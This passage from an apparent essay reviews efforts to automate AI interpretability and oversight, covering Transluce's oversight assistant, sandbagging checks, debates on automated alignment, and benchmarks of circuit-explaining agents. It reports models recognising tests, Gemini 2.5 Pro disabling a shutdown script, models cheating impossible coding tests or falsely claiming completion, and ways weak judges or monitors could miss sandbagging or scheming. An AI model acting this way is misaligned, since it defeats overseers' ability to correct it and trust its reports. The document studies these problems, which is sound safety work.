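Steinhardt estimates that there are at least 10,000 papers on the science of machine learning, each describing about ten usable experiments. An AI assistant would turn these experiments into roughly 100,000 programs. Running each program on about 10,000 inputs would give a billion records, or about a trillion tokens, the scale of data developers use to train models with tens of billions of parameters.

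One sample program comes from a paper on steering Llama 2. Claude turned the paper's method into a script that runs Qwen2.5-7B on pairs of answers to claims such as "the Earth is flat", one agreeing with the user and one correcting them. The script computes the average difference between the activations for the two kinds of answer. It uses a different model and layer from the paper, but Transluce accepts this because the recorded numbers come from running the script, not from the paper or Claude.

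The runs could be expensive. The sandbagging check needs 40 responses from the subject model each time, so a billion similar runs would need 40 billion responses. Many experiments would cost less because they only read activations, but those that fine-tune the subject model could cost more. The data also describes only one subject model, so a developer that releases a new model every few months would presumably have to repeat at least some of the work.

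Choosing the inputs is harder than writing the programs, and the plan lists it among the parts that still need testing. Transluce might ask a language model to invent inputs, which could lack variety, or adapt real text, which may not fit the experiment. The choice sets the second column of the table above. If biology made up 1% of the runs and everyday writing 69%, the assistant should propose biology only 9% of the time, even though the subject model's sandbagging would be unchanged. Transluce concedes that an unnatural set of inputs could lead to poor inferences. Schwettmann has similarly said that investigator agents learn which situations can trigger a failure, but not how often those situations arise in real use.

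The plan also shows that Transluce is still far from independent of the frontier developers. Claude, a general-purpose model from one of the companies under scrutiny, writes programs, invents tasks and judges some of the results. The finished assistant might be a specialist that anyone could run, but Claude would have helped make its training data.

### Reinforcement learning for rare behaviours

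Prediction alone probably won't find very rare behaviours. A model trained on the records can suggest plausible prompts, but few will trigger behaviours that developers have worked to suppress. The next phase therefore uses reinforcement learning, in which the assistant reasons, submits a proposal, receives a score and tries again.

A proposal is a whole family of prompts and responses, which the assistant describes as a probability distribution, Q. For each sampled pair, the reward is

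log P(prompt) + log P(response given prompt) − log Q(prompt, response) + λ × judge's score

and the program averages this over many pairs. The first term is higher for natural prompts. The second is higher for responses that the subject model would readily give. The third rewards variety, because an assistant that puts all its probability on one prompt gets little from it. The last term is the judge's verdict on whether the behaviour occurred, and the number λ sets how much that verdict counts.

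Transluce illustrates this with an imagined search for cases in which a model spontaneously switches languages in the middle of a response. The assistant first proposes prompts that ask for a mixture of English and Spanish. This fails, since a switch on request isn't spontaneous. By the third attempt it proposes questions that are closely tied to another language, such as what the Portuguese word "saudade" means. With λ at 5, the scores are:

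| Part of the reward | First proposal | Third proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalness of the prompt | −29.7 | −12.8 |
| Likelihood of the response | −13.8 | −5.2 |
| 5 × judge's score | 0.45 | 3.30 |
| Total, leaving out variety | −43.05 | −14.70 |

Of the 28.35 points gained, 25.5 come from more natural prompts and more likely responses. This objective is suitable for finding failures that ordinary users might run into. It is less suitable for finding the odd prompts that an attacker might write, unless λ is much larger. At λ = 100, the improvement in the judge's score alone would add 57 points.

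The calculation requires the probability that the subject model assigns to each response. Anyone can compute this for an open-weight model, but doing so for a closed model requires the developer's cooperation, as does any experiment that reads or changes the model's activations. The oversight from outside the companies that Transluce wants therefore depends on either open models that resemble the closed ones or arrangements for access.

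### The staged tests

Steinhardt models the plan on the progression from GPT-1 to GPT-4, in which each model did well enough to justify a larger one. The plan announces in advance what Transluce expects to see at every stage:

| Stage | Training | Approximate scale | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few tasks, each on its own | 10,000 records; 1–8 billion parameters | Steady progress on easy tasks and the first movement on hard ones |
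| 2 | About 100 tasks together | 100,000 records; 8–30 billion parameters | Practice on many tasks improves performance on each |
| 3 | A broad mixture of tasks | 1–10 million records; 30–100 billion parameters | Success without task-specific training, eventually beating stage 1 |
| 4 | Reinforcement learning on finding behaviours | Not given | Results close to those of evolutionary search with equal computing power |
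| 5 | Reinforcement learning on many kinds of task | Not given | Broad training beats training on a single kind |

Evolutionary search, the comparison in stage 4, repeatedly alters the most successful prompts and keeps the best of the new ones.

After these stages, Transluce would teach the assistant to talk with users. A person would ask a question in plain language and receive a program, an explanation of how it captures the question, some proposed inputs and the records from running the program on them. They could then run the program themselves. An AI would produce most of the training examples by writing a question to match each existing program. People would write some questions too and rate the answers.

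Transluce deserves credit for publishing the stages in advance, because outsiders will be able to see if the plan falls behind. The comparison with GPT is less convincing as evidence, because GPT is a research programme already known to have succeeded. The stages also leave out Steinhardt's own measure of success, which is whether people who use the assistant end up with more accurate beliefs about the subject model. The first five stages mostly track prediction and search, and in the last, people rate whether a program matches the question.

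Steinhardt (2026) presented the first results in *Oversight Foundation Models* on 1 September, soon after the plan came out. The results include assistants with up to 1.1 trillion parameters, more than ten times the largest size in the table. Few universities or nonprofits could afford to train models that large.

### Does every well-defined question fit?

The plan depends on Transluce's oversight-as-inference hypothesis, which is that any well-defined oversight question can be written as Bayesian inference about the outputs of a Python program. The program may run experiments on the subject model and call on the oversight assistant, other AI models and human judges.

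Transluce supports the hypothesis with eight varied worked examples. One is finding fine-tuning data with surprising side effects, such as data that makes a model talk as if the year were before 1900 even though none of the data does. Another is testing whether a model's written reasoning determines its answer, by substituting reasoning that points to a different answer and checking whether the model changes its answer.

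The hypothesis is probably true, but partly because it allows so much. If a question counts as well-defined only when someone can specify a procedure for answering it, a programmer can usually write that procedure as code. Human judges make this easier, since the program can pass the difficult part to them. The main practical concern is whether the program answers the question its user meant to ask.

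Transluce's check for a hidden objective doesn't always capture what the term means. It looks for a goal and a kind of task where the model's replies usually advance the goal, but the model usually denies pursuing it when asked. Suppose a company tells a model to keep a server running, and the model happens to run on that server. Its replies help it avoid being shut down. If asked whether it is trying to avoid shutdown, it truthfully says no, because it is following the company's instructions. The check would report a hidden objective where there is none. Someone could add a condition to exclude this case, but only if they anticipated it.

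Questions about absence raise another difficulty, because they can satisfy the hypothesis without having answers that are easy to verify. Transluce's overall argument needs questions that meet both conditions. "Does this model ever sandbag?" fits the format well enough, as a question about the probability that any natural kind of task produces a large gap. But if the assistant answers that the probability is one in a million, no single run can confirm it.

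### Can the training data be wrong?

Transluce says that its training data can never be "wrong", because running the program supplies the correct output. This is true in the narrow sense that the data accurately records what the program produced, without relying on human labels. But the program may not measure what its name suggests.

The sandbagging check contains an example of this. Its instructions tell the judge to rate replies from 0 to 10, but according to the plan's notes on notation, judges return a number between 0 and 1. On that scale the two averages can differ by at most 1, so the gap can never exceed the threshold of 1.5. The invented averages of 7.8 and 5.9, for instance, would become 0.78 and 0.59, a gap of 0.19. The program would run without error and record "false" for every model, however blatantly it sandbagged. This is presumably a slip in illustrative code and is easy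 to fix, but many such slips could go unnoticed among 100,000 AI-written programs.

A program with the right scale can still measure the wrong thing. For example, the safety label might make the subject model more cautious, so that it writes shorter replies with more warnings, and the judge gives these lower marks for technical skill. An irrelevant label, such as one marking the task as an internal memo, would help as a control. If it produced a gap of 1.7, only 0.2 of the original 1.9 would be specific to safety evaluations.

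The judge, Qwen3-32B, may also be too weak to notice a subtle flaw that a much stronger model had put into its code on purpose, in which case the check would miss real sandbagging. Transluce partly allows for this in its imagined search, where a weaker judge scores the practice attempts and Claude Opus 4.8 scores the final one. An assistant that had learned to satisfy only the weaker judge would then score badly on the final attempt. The stronger judge also has limits, though. Programs that call the oversight assistant have a similar weakness, since their results are only as good as the assistant was when they ran.

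Chance produces errors too. Suppose a model never sandbags, but the difference in score between its two replies to a task has a standard deviation of 3 points. The average difference over 20 tasks then has a standard error of about 0.67, and it will exceed 1.5 by luck in about 1.3% of runs. Among 1,000 kinds of task, that gives about 13 false alarms, and an assistant told to look for large differences may pick out those. Because the results are easy to verify, repeating the check with fresh tasks would eliminate nearly all of the 13.

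Transluce has a good reply to most of these objections when it comes to training. An assistant can still learn from a poorly designed experiment how the subject model and the judge behave. It might even learn that Qwen gives low marks to short, cautious replies. The errors become dangerous later, when a person asks a question in ordinary language, receives a program and takes its output as the answer. Someone then has to notice that the judge is weak or the control is missing, and they can't find that out by running the code.

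### Tasks that are hard to verify

The biggest challenge for Transluce is tasks where even experts can't tell whether an answer is right. A commenter on Steinhardt's January argument gave two examples. One was a reward hack sophisticated enough to fool expert programmers, where a model gets a high score without properly doing the task. The other was a model sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, on safety research, where nobody knows how good the work ought to have been.

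Steinhardt replied that he hopes such properties reduce to simpler concepts that people can verify. A capable enough assistant could understand each concept and how they fit together, and so understand complex reasoning that nobody could check directly.

This is plausible for many reward hacks. An investigator could test separately whether the code treats the known test cases specially, whether its score falls on new tests, and whether the model's activations represent the grading system while it writes the code. Each question is much easier to answer than "Did the model cheat?", and three positive answers would be strong evidence that it did.

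But small errors add up when an answer has many parts. If a conclusion depends on five independent checks and each is 95% reliable, all five will be right only 77% of the time. The checks can also miss something that appears only in combination, just as patching one component at a time misses effects that require two. Someone must still judge whether these particular parts together amount to cheating, and none of the individual checks can verify that judgement.

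Sandbagging on safety research is harder to break down. The program in Transluce's plan compares a model's work with and without a sign that it is being tested. If the model held back equally in both conditions, the comparison would show no difference. To detect this kind of sandbagging, an investigator needs other evidence of what the model could have done, perhaps from its activations or from fine-tuning it to try harder. An investigator could write both experiments as programs of the kind the plan describes, but would already need to know what concealed ability looks like inside a model to interpret the results.

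## The doubters' case: more analysis is not more understanding

The developers and Transluce disagree about which AI should do the analysis, but both expect more analysis to bring more understanding. The doubters question whether it will. Few of them oppose automation, and most would like interpretability agents to succeed, but they worry that a shortage of labour is only one of the obstacles. Researchers may also lack the right concepts, or reliable ways to tell good work from bad, and the people responsible for a model may be unable to use what the agents find.

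### Agents can multiply the wrong work

If features or circuits are the wrong units, agents will only produce more wrong descriptions. The best evidence for this worry comes from Google DeepMind's interpretability team. In December 2025, a year before Anthropic's team changed its priorities, the DeepMind team explained why it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks, though it didn't offer this as an argument against automation.

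Smith and colleagues spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, hoping to turn any activation into something a person could read. They measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder reconstructed activations with a given number of active features, and new designs improved that accuracy. Yet after about six months they had learned little about whether their goal was realistic. Nobody knew how small the reconstruction error had to be, or what reducing it would let anyone do.

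The team led by Nanda learned more by testing autoencoders on practical tasks. They had expected a classifier built from a few interpretable features to handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary one, but it mostly didn't. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said that autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations researchers hadn't thought of, but did worse than much simpler methods when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

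A team of agents might have done those six months of work in a week and learned just as little, because automation speeds up progress on whatever score researchers have chosen, whether or not that score matters.

The team gave several reasons why a complete account still seemed far off, and extra labour doesn't obviously remove any of them:

- Autoencoders leave an error that shows no sign of disappearing. Larger ones pick up concepts that smaller ones missed, so the error contains real concepts as well as noise.
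- Backup components muddy the results of interventions.
- Models increasingly work through long written reasoning, conversations and software tools, while most interpretability methods study the computation behind a single token.

The team suspects that networks contain some orderly structure, which explains the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. Researchers have made progress on the orderly structure but very little on the rules of thumb. Agents that copy the published successes would probably look for more orderly structure.

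Two investigations also suggest that researchers were not held back by a lack of analysis. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, largely because the model had become good at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers took the difference in activations between two contrasting prompts, one of which suggested a test, and subtracted it while the model ran. Misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Autoencoders, which the field had worked on for years, did no better than this simple subtraction.

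In the other case, Google DeepMind's team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and guessed that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied, so they did not need to examine its activations.

#### Nanda on guarantees

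Nanda once hoped to understand so much of a model that the unexplained part would be too small to hide deception. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded in July 2025, he said he no longer sees a realistic way to get there. He doesn't think any other method will provide a guarantee either, and compares the task to guaranteeing that a particular person will never betray you.

He used to see a low chance that interpretability would be an "incredibly big deal" and now sees a high chance that it will be a "medium big deal". Wiblin, who interviewed him, gives a rough target: picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help, if other techniques fill the gaps. At that rate, about a fifth of the concepts in use would go unnoticed on average. That might be good enough to explain many incidents, but it could miss the one plan that a deceptive model may need to hide.

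#### The reply: score agents on what they achieve

The same team makes a strong case for automation. It counts investigations that agents can already run among the field's achievements. In a companion piece, Google DeepMind argues that researchers have to automate interpretability as models grow, and that today's agents "are the worst they will ever be". One proposal is to send an agent to investigate whenever a monitor flags suspicious behaviour. There would be few investigations, so each could be expensive, though it would still cost less than a person's time.

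The team responds to bad measures by testing findings on what it calls proxy tasks, objective tests that stand in for a larger goal. Researchers might try to discover a hidden goal that colleagues have trained into a model, or find the smallest change to a prompt that stops a model deceiving its user. An agent working on such a task doesn't need the correct theory of units, because it can try neurons, features or ordinary prompting and keep whatever works.

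The team describes its aim as "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration", meaning that it looks for evidence about one suspicious incident and does not try to clear a model of everything. It doesn't claim that such tests could rule out a danger.

Proxy tasks can mislead too. The team gives the example of a lie detector that only catches a model thinking "I should lie now", which would score very well on a badly chosen benchmark but miss strategic deception. A commenter on the team's post raised a deeper objection: nobody could have planned the most important breakthroughs by their expected uses. Newton and Darwin would have struggled to say what their theories were for before they had them. If interpretability needs an idea of that kind, agents rewarded for success on today's tasks may never look for it. The team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but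 thinks too many already do, and tries to limit open-ended exploration to about two weeks before checking for results. Agents could relax that limit, because two weeks without results would use computing power instead of a researcher's time.

### Research that is hard to judge is hard to delegate

Even with the right concepts, someone has to tell whether an agent's work is any good. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), divides research into three kinds by how people judge it. Applied to interpretability, the division looks like this:

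| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example in interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | A precise score | Reducing an autoencoder's error |
| Normal science | Experiments, predictions and mathematics | Explaining a circuit and intervening to test the explanation |
| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing | Deciding whether the findings make a model safe enough to deploy |

Carlsmith expects conceptual research to be the hardest to automate, because people have a good record of judging normal science but a poor one of settling conceptual disputes. When people can't judge the work well, agents can learn to flatter their biases or cheat on the tests, or can leave them with no idea what to think. A mistake in the argument that a model is safe may also be impossible to undo, whereas a mistake in research on making models more capable usually means a failed training run and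 another attempt.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), published by the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the fullest version of this doubt. It argues that automated research could convince people that a dangerous model is safe even if every agent is trying to help. Jacob Pfau, whose case for automation depends on progress that can be scored, is a co-author. The paper focuses on tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people misjudge in systematic ways. Two of these tasks matter a great deal for interpretability.

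#### What does a finding mean?

Nobody can safely measure how an advanced model would behave if it had a real chance to cause a catastrophe. Researchers instead study substitutes, such as a classifier that detects deception from a model's activations, and then judge how far the results apply to the actual danger. Agents can easily run these experiments, but that judgement is much harder to check.

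The Sonnet 4.5 result, for example, has two possible explanations. The obvious one is that the model behaves worse when it doesn't think it is being tested. The other is that the subtracted pattern also contained something related to good behaviour, in which case the researchers partly caused the misconduct they found. Google DeepMind's team doesn't believe this happened, but calls it an important possibility to check. Repeating the subtraction a thousand times would confirm the 8% figure but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

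#### How much do the findings add up to?

A safety decision normally combines many findings, and combining them is hard when they share assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a model is not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). If all ten rely on the same theory of how models work, they provide much less reassurance than ten independent papers would.

Suppose, for illustration, that investigators start with a 20% chance that the model is scheming, and each study produces a result that is twice as likely from an honest model as from a scheming one. If the studies are independent, ten of them reduce the chance of scheming to about 1 in 4,000. But suppose they share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and that if it is false, the results will look reassuring whether or not the model is scheming. The chance of scheming is then about 1 in 40,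 a hundred times higher, and another thousand studies that share the assumption would barely change it.

This is perhaps the clearest case where more analysis doesn't bring more understanding. It is especially relevant to agents because copies of one model have the same training and are likely to make similar mistakes. Human researchers also share assumptions, but they usually differ more from each other.

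#### Would agents' errors be harder to catch?

Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' mistakes to be hard for human reviewers to catch, because training on human approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents can also make mistakes that no human colleague would make, so reviewers don't look for them. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model under study that it is being tested.

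Models from early 2026 gave some reason for concern. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. Because the tasks were impossible, these figures don't show how often models would err in ordinary research. But current methods may also be unable to answer some interpretability questions, so it matters whether an agent admits when it can't find an answer.

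Science usually recovers from bad judgement through repeated testing. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible aether, until later experiments and theory led physicists to abandon the idea. But Bowkis and colleagues fear that an AI developer might discover its error only after releasing a dangerous model.

#### The reply: interpretability is among the easier cases

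Carlsmith puts circuit analysis and the search for hidden goals in the middle category, with physics and biology. Experiments on a model are quicker and more direct than those in most sciences, as Tan also argues. Carlsmith also points out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is generally very pessimistic about handing alignment research to AI, has made an exception for interpretability because "you can actually see the results and verify that they're good results".

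*Prospects for Alignment Automation* similarly argues that automated progress on interpretability is likely because programs can verify that progress. But it adds that straightforward automation may help only with safety problems whose objectives people can specify well, which excludes much of what a safety decision requires.

Carlsmith proposes automating the research that people can judge and using it to improve their judgement of the rest. For example, agents could insert subtle errors into research and test which kinds of AI assistance help reviewers find them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new, highly informative studies. Another agent would try to predict the original conclusions from these studies alone, and its success would show how much they had preserved. People could then check these few studies thoroughly instead of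 skimming thousands.

These are sensible ideas, but each depends on having some known answers to practise on. This creates a difficulty for interpretability. According to Tan, automation won't advance the field unless evaluation is partly automated too, and nobody yet has the tools to evaluate the evaluators. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* doubts that effort alone can close the gap, since developers can ultimately measure capability by something as concrete as revenue, while alignment depends on fallible human judgement.

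The reply therefore works well for an agent's claim about a circuit, but less well for the claim that a model is safe, even if every circuit claim behind the safety claim is true.

### An explanation that only machines can use

Even if the agents choose the right concepts and make no mistakes, Olah's wish for humans to understand neural networks could still go unfulfilled. The people who deploy a model would then be responsible for a decision they couldn't question.

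The Oxford researcher Fazl Barez wants to automate interpretability in a way that avoids this. The research agenda by Barez, in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (January 2026), imagines a doctor who uses an AI model and disagrees with its advice about surgery:

1. The doctor asks which factors the model considered.
2. An agent passes the question to a trained explainer, which mentions heart condition, age, body mass index and hair colour.
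3. The doctor replies that hair colour should not matter.
4. The agent finds the components involved, compares ways of changing them and permanently alters the model.
5. The agent tests whether the change worked and whether it damaged anything else.

Barez judges an explanation by whether it helps an expert notice that something is wrong. By this standard, an explanation fails if it persuades a doctor to trust a wrong diagnosis. The doctor doesn't have to learn what an attention head is. The proposed experiments would plant errors in a model's answers and measure how many of them experts catch, how quickly they do so and how often they reject a correct answer.

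Barez therefore criticises explainers, including Transluce's, that learn mainly by predicting answers, because they might produce explanations that sound right and score well without helping anyone catch a mistake. Barez still wants to use these explainers as components, and disagrees with Transluce less than this criticism suggests, because Steinhardt also wants to judge an assistant by what its users learn. But Barez would make experts' corrections the main source of feedback, while Transluce would start from a trillion tokens of experimental records.

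#### Problems with relying on experts

Barez treats the result of an intervention as the ground truth for an explanation. If changing the supposed cause fixes the problem, the explanation captured something real. This is a better test than plausibility, but the hair-colour example shows how it can fail. One proposed method alters the model until the explainer answers "no" when asked whether hair colour influenced the decision. The agent then checks the result by asking the same explainer the same question, so the model could pass even if the alteration changed only the signal that the explainer reads. Barez's fuller plan also includes tests on varied patients, which would have to provide most of the evidence that the problem was fixed.

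The expert can also be wrong. In another of Barez's examples, a patient has a cough and is breathless after a long flight. The model suggests a lung infection, and Barez treats jet lag as the more reasonable diagnosis. But jet lag causes neither symptom, and breathlessness after a long flight can be a sign of a blood clot in the lung. A doctor who "corrected" the model this way would permanently make it more dangerous for similar patients. Barez acknowledges that experts are scarce, that they disagree and have blind spots, and that many separate corrections might interact badly.

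Explanations are also harder to check in AI safety, which Barez names as the main application. A doctor can spot a bad explanation by using knowledge of patients that didn't come from the model. Safety researchers can question an explanation, but they have much less to compare it with, because nobody has comparable experience of advanced models that scheme.

#### The reply: people can learn from machines, or check how they work

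One answer is that people may be able to learn machine concepts. Nanda told 80,000 Hours about a study in which researchers extracted strategic ideas from AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program. They found positions that AlphaZero could solve but grandmasters, including former world champions, could not, and built lessons around them. The grandmasters reported learning something new. Nanda knew of no other case in which people had extracted superhuman knowledge from a model this way, and he noted that it took a lot of work and that chess is easier in many ways. Still, the study shows that the best human experts can learn an idea that was at first beyond them.

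The other answer is that people often rely on work they can't follow. In Carlsmith's example, a reader who can't check the physics in a string theory textbook can still consider the review process and the reputations of the professors who wrote it. Similarly, developers could test an interpretability agent on many models whose workings they know, and then trust it on one they don't. This is reasonable if the agent behaves similarly in both settings. But as Bowkis and colleagues point out, nobody can measure how well an agent's skill carries over to a task if nobody can judge its performance on that task.

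### Where the sides part

Some of these disagreements are about values, such as how much of an explanation a responsible person ought to understand. Most are about facts, and they come down to six points:

| Point | Hopes for agents | Doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Present skill | Agents already design useful experiments and explain components | They may recall published answers, or report tests they never ran |
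| Value in real audits | Agents find problems that people would miss | Finding planted problems may not prepare them for real ones |
| Scaling | Better agents and trained explainers will keep up with larger models | Larger models may outgrow both the budget and the methods |
| Checkability | Interventions and new predictions expose false explanations | People still have to judge what the findings mean together |
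| Adversarial pressure | Internal evidence can reveal what a model's words and actions hide | The subject model or the agent may mislead investigators |
| Timing | Good agents will arrive before the models that most need explaining | They may arrive too late, or be dangerous themselves by then |

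## How well agents explain the parts of a model

The simplest way to test an interpretability agent is to give it part of a model that people have already explained and compare the explanations. Haklay and colleagues did this in March 2026 with their agent built on Claude Opus 4.1. Its explanations came close to the experts', but so did those of a one-shot system that did not choose its own experiments. Three later studies used other tests and found more favourable but still mixed evidence that experimenting helps agents.

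### Six published circuits

The team collected six analyses in which researchers had identified a circuit, described what its components do and grouped them by role. Most of the components are attention heads. One circuit also includes MLP layers, the blocks of neurons within a model's layers.

| What the model has to do | Subject model | Components | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete "John gave a drink to" with "Mary" | GPT-2 Small | 18 heads | 6 |
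| The same | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Give a war that began in 1732 a later end date | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads, 4 MLP layers | 2 |
| Finish the acronym of "Chief Executive Officer" | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Name the colour of one object in a list | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Say which object is in a given box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

The agent received the list of components, so it only had to explain them. It could patch activations, check which earlier tokens a head reads from, and apply the logit lens, which translates a component's output into the tokens it makes more likely. Over three runs of all six circuits, it made 6,382 tool calls in roughly 450 investigations of single components.

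The one-shot system also used Claude Opus 4.1, but a program chose the evidence. The program ran every tool on ten prompts, picked ten alternative prompts at random for the patching, and gave Claude all the results at once.

GPT-5 then judged each explanation by matching it to one of the human descriptions for that circuit. The team also had Claude sort the components into groups and compared its groups with the experts'. Both systems did fairly well but did not consistently match the experts, and neither was clearly ahead.

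The matching test does not require precise explanations. In the circuit for dates, all eight attention heads belong to one group and all four MLP layers to the other. An explanation that said a component looks up the starting year could match the right group even if it was vague about the arithmetic. A more precise explanation would score no higher, so the test could hide a real advantage of the agent.

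Some of the agent's research did not count toward its score. When it studied the head that copies "Mary" to the end of the sentence, it wrote new prompts to test whether the head also works with verbs other than giving, and with companies in place of people. It concluded that the head responds only to human names. The judge compared this with the published description, which doesn't mention that limit, so the extra detail could not raise the score even if it was correct.

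### When the published answer is doubtful

Some of the human answers may be wrong. Researchers had described head 6 in layer 2 of Pythia-160M as a "previous-token head", which reads from the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues then checked the head on 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

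The circuit that tracks objects in boxes has a similar problem. Its largest group contains 40 "value fetcher" heads, which supposedly find the correct object and copy it. In a test on 500 examples, 28 of them attended most strongly to the correct object less than half the time, and one did so in only 2% of examples. This doesn't refute the group's label, because a head can contribute without giving the correct object most of its attention. However, an agent could lose marks for accurately describing one of these 28 heads, so nobody knows how high a perfect agent would score on these six circuits.

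### Remembering and guessing

An agent may also get the right answer without investigating. The circuit for the Mary and John sentence is famous among interpretability researchers, and when the team asked Claude Opus 4.1 to describe it from memory, Claude gave each head's layer, number and role. It correctly listed all three heads that copy the right name and all four that suppress the repeated one. GPT-5, the judge, had also memorized parts of the circuit.

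Claude's transcripts gave little sign of this. It never said that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations avoided the published terminology. Its answers contained errors, even though it could have recited much of the published account. Anyone who read only the transcripts would probably have concluded that Claude was working everything out for itself.

Informed guessing is harder to rule out. Claude said it didn't know the circuit for tracking which object is in which box, but it predicted that some attention heads would link each object to its box, others would find the box being asked about, and later ones would copy the object into the answer. The published account is broadly similar. A simple task can be done in only a limited number of sensible ways, and a model trained on a lot of interpretability research can probably name most of them.

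To see whether Claude was using its experiments at all, the team corrupted the results. They shuffled each set of numbers and mixed the shuffled version with the original, in proportions set by a noise level between 0 and 1. Suppose a head gives "Mary" 80% of its attention and four other words 5% each, and the shuffle moves the 80% to "store":

| Noise level | Attention to "Mary" | Attention to "store" |
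|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 42.5% | 42.5% |
| 0.7 | 27.5% | 57.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 80% |

Both systems did almost as well as before at the lower noise levels, but their accuracy fell substantially when the noise level exceeded 0.7. If Claude had been reciting the published answer, the noise would have made no difference, so memory alone can't explain the results.

Memory may still have helped Claude. The systems' resistance to moderate noise could mean that Claude was filling gaps from memory, or that it identified the correct name by comparing prompts, since that name keeps reappearing while the shuffle promotes a different word each time. Claude might also have used memory to decide which hypotheses to consider, then used the experiments to choose between them. The team ran this test only on the Mary and John circuit in GPT-2 Small.

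### Swapping the weights of two heads

Haklay and colleagues also proposed a way to score an agent without human answers. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's behaviour. The measurement works as follows:

1. Take two heads from the circuit and swap the weights that determine which tokens each head reads from.
2. Run the model and measure how far its next-token probabilities have moved. The team used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge.
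3. Undo the swap, then do the same with the weights that determine what information each head passes on.
4. Average the two distances over 40 prompts.

This gives a distance between every pair of heads. The silhouette score measures how well a proposed grouping fits these distances. For each head, let *a* be its average distance from the others in its group and *b* its average distance from the heads in the nearest other group. The head's score is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of *a* and *b*. A head with *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.3 scores 0.33, while a head that is closer to another group than to its own gets a negative score. The grouping's score is the average over all heads.

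| Circuit | Random groups | Experts | Agent, average | One-shot, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The experts beat random grouping on every circuit, which suggests the measure picks up something real. But their scores are low, and on coloured objects their groups are barely distinct. The agent beat the one-shot system on two circuits and lost on three, mostly by less than the variation between runs.

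The agent's best grouping scored higher than the experts' on three of the five circuits. A researcher could generate many groupings and keep the best, though its score will overstate how well the system usually performs. The method also cannot check an agent's description of a group, so an agent could correctly group two interchangeable heads but be wrong about what they do.

### New circuits with known answers

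One way to avoid both doubtful answers and remembered ones is to build circuits that nobody has written about. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 84 small models made for this purpose. A compiler turns a short program into a model, and further training makes the model's weights look more natural while keeping each step of the program in a known component. The researchers left out two versions of the Mary and John task because agents might remember the answer.

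One of these models reads a list of letters and calculates, at each position, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". Given "c, x, a", it returns 0, 1/2 and 1/3. One component marks each "x" and another averages the marks. The agent gets five input-output examples and a list of the components. It must explain what each component does and work out the overall task.

The researchers' agent, HyVE, observes a component, proposes a hypothesis and writes code for an intervention to test it. If the hypothesis fails, it tries another, up to a limit of three. They ran it with four different language models:

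| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of component correct | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of description, 0 to 1 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Overall task correct | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The first row overstates how good the agents are. The components come in only five types, and 72 of the 163 belong to the most common one, so an agent that always gave that answer would score 44%. The descriptions are a harder test. Two AI judges marked each description as wrong, partly right or right, and the lower mark counted. The best agent scored only 0.59.

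The agents were good at forming hypotheses but had trouble testing them. On a sample of 17 components, human raters found that the hypotheses of the three strongest models almost always followed from what the agent had observed. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, with an average rating of 1.71 out of 2, but only about half its code ran. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote reliable code, but its tests were weaker, with an average rating of 1.24. Many of the failures were ordinary programming mistakes, such as mismatched arrays or token positions that were off by one. That is encouraging for the developers' case, because they are already improving the agents' coding for other reasons.

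Because the circuits were new, agents could not recall the answer, but they could still guess it. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, as HyVE did, but without HyVE's fixed sequence of steps. Claude Code identified the overall task in 77% of cases, as often as HyVE did. But it intervened on the model in only 15 of the 31 cases. It relied on observation in 12, and in the other four it never loaded the model and inferred the task from the examples. Chenhao Tan's group saw similar shortcuts while building MechEvalAgent. Claude Code did worse than HyVE on the individual components, whose functions are harder to guess from a model's inputs and outputs.

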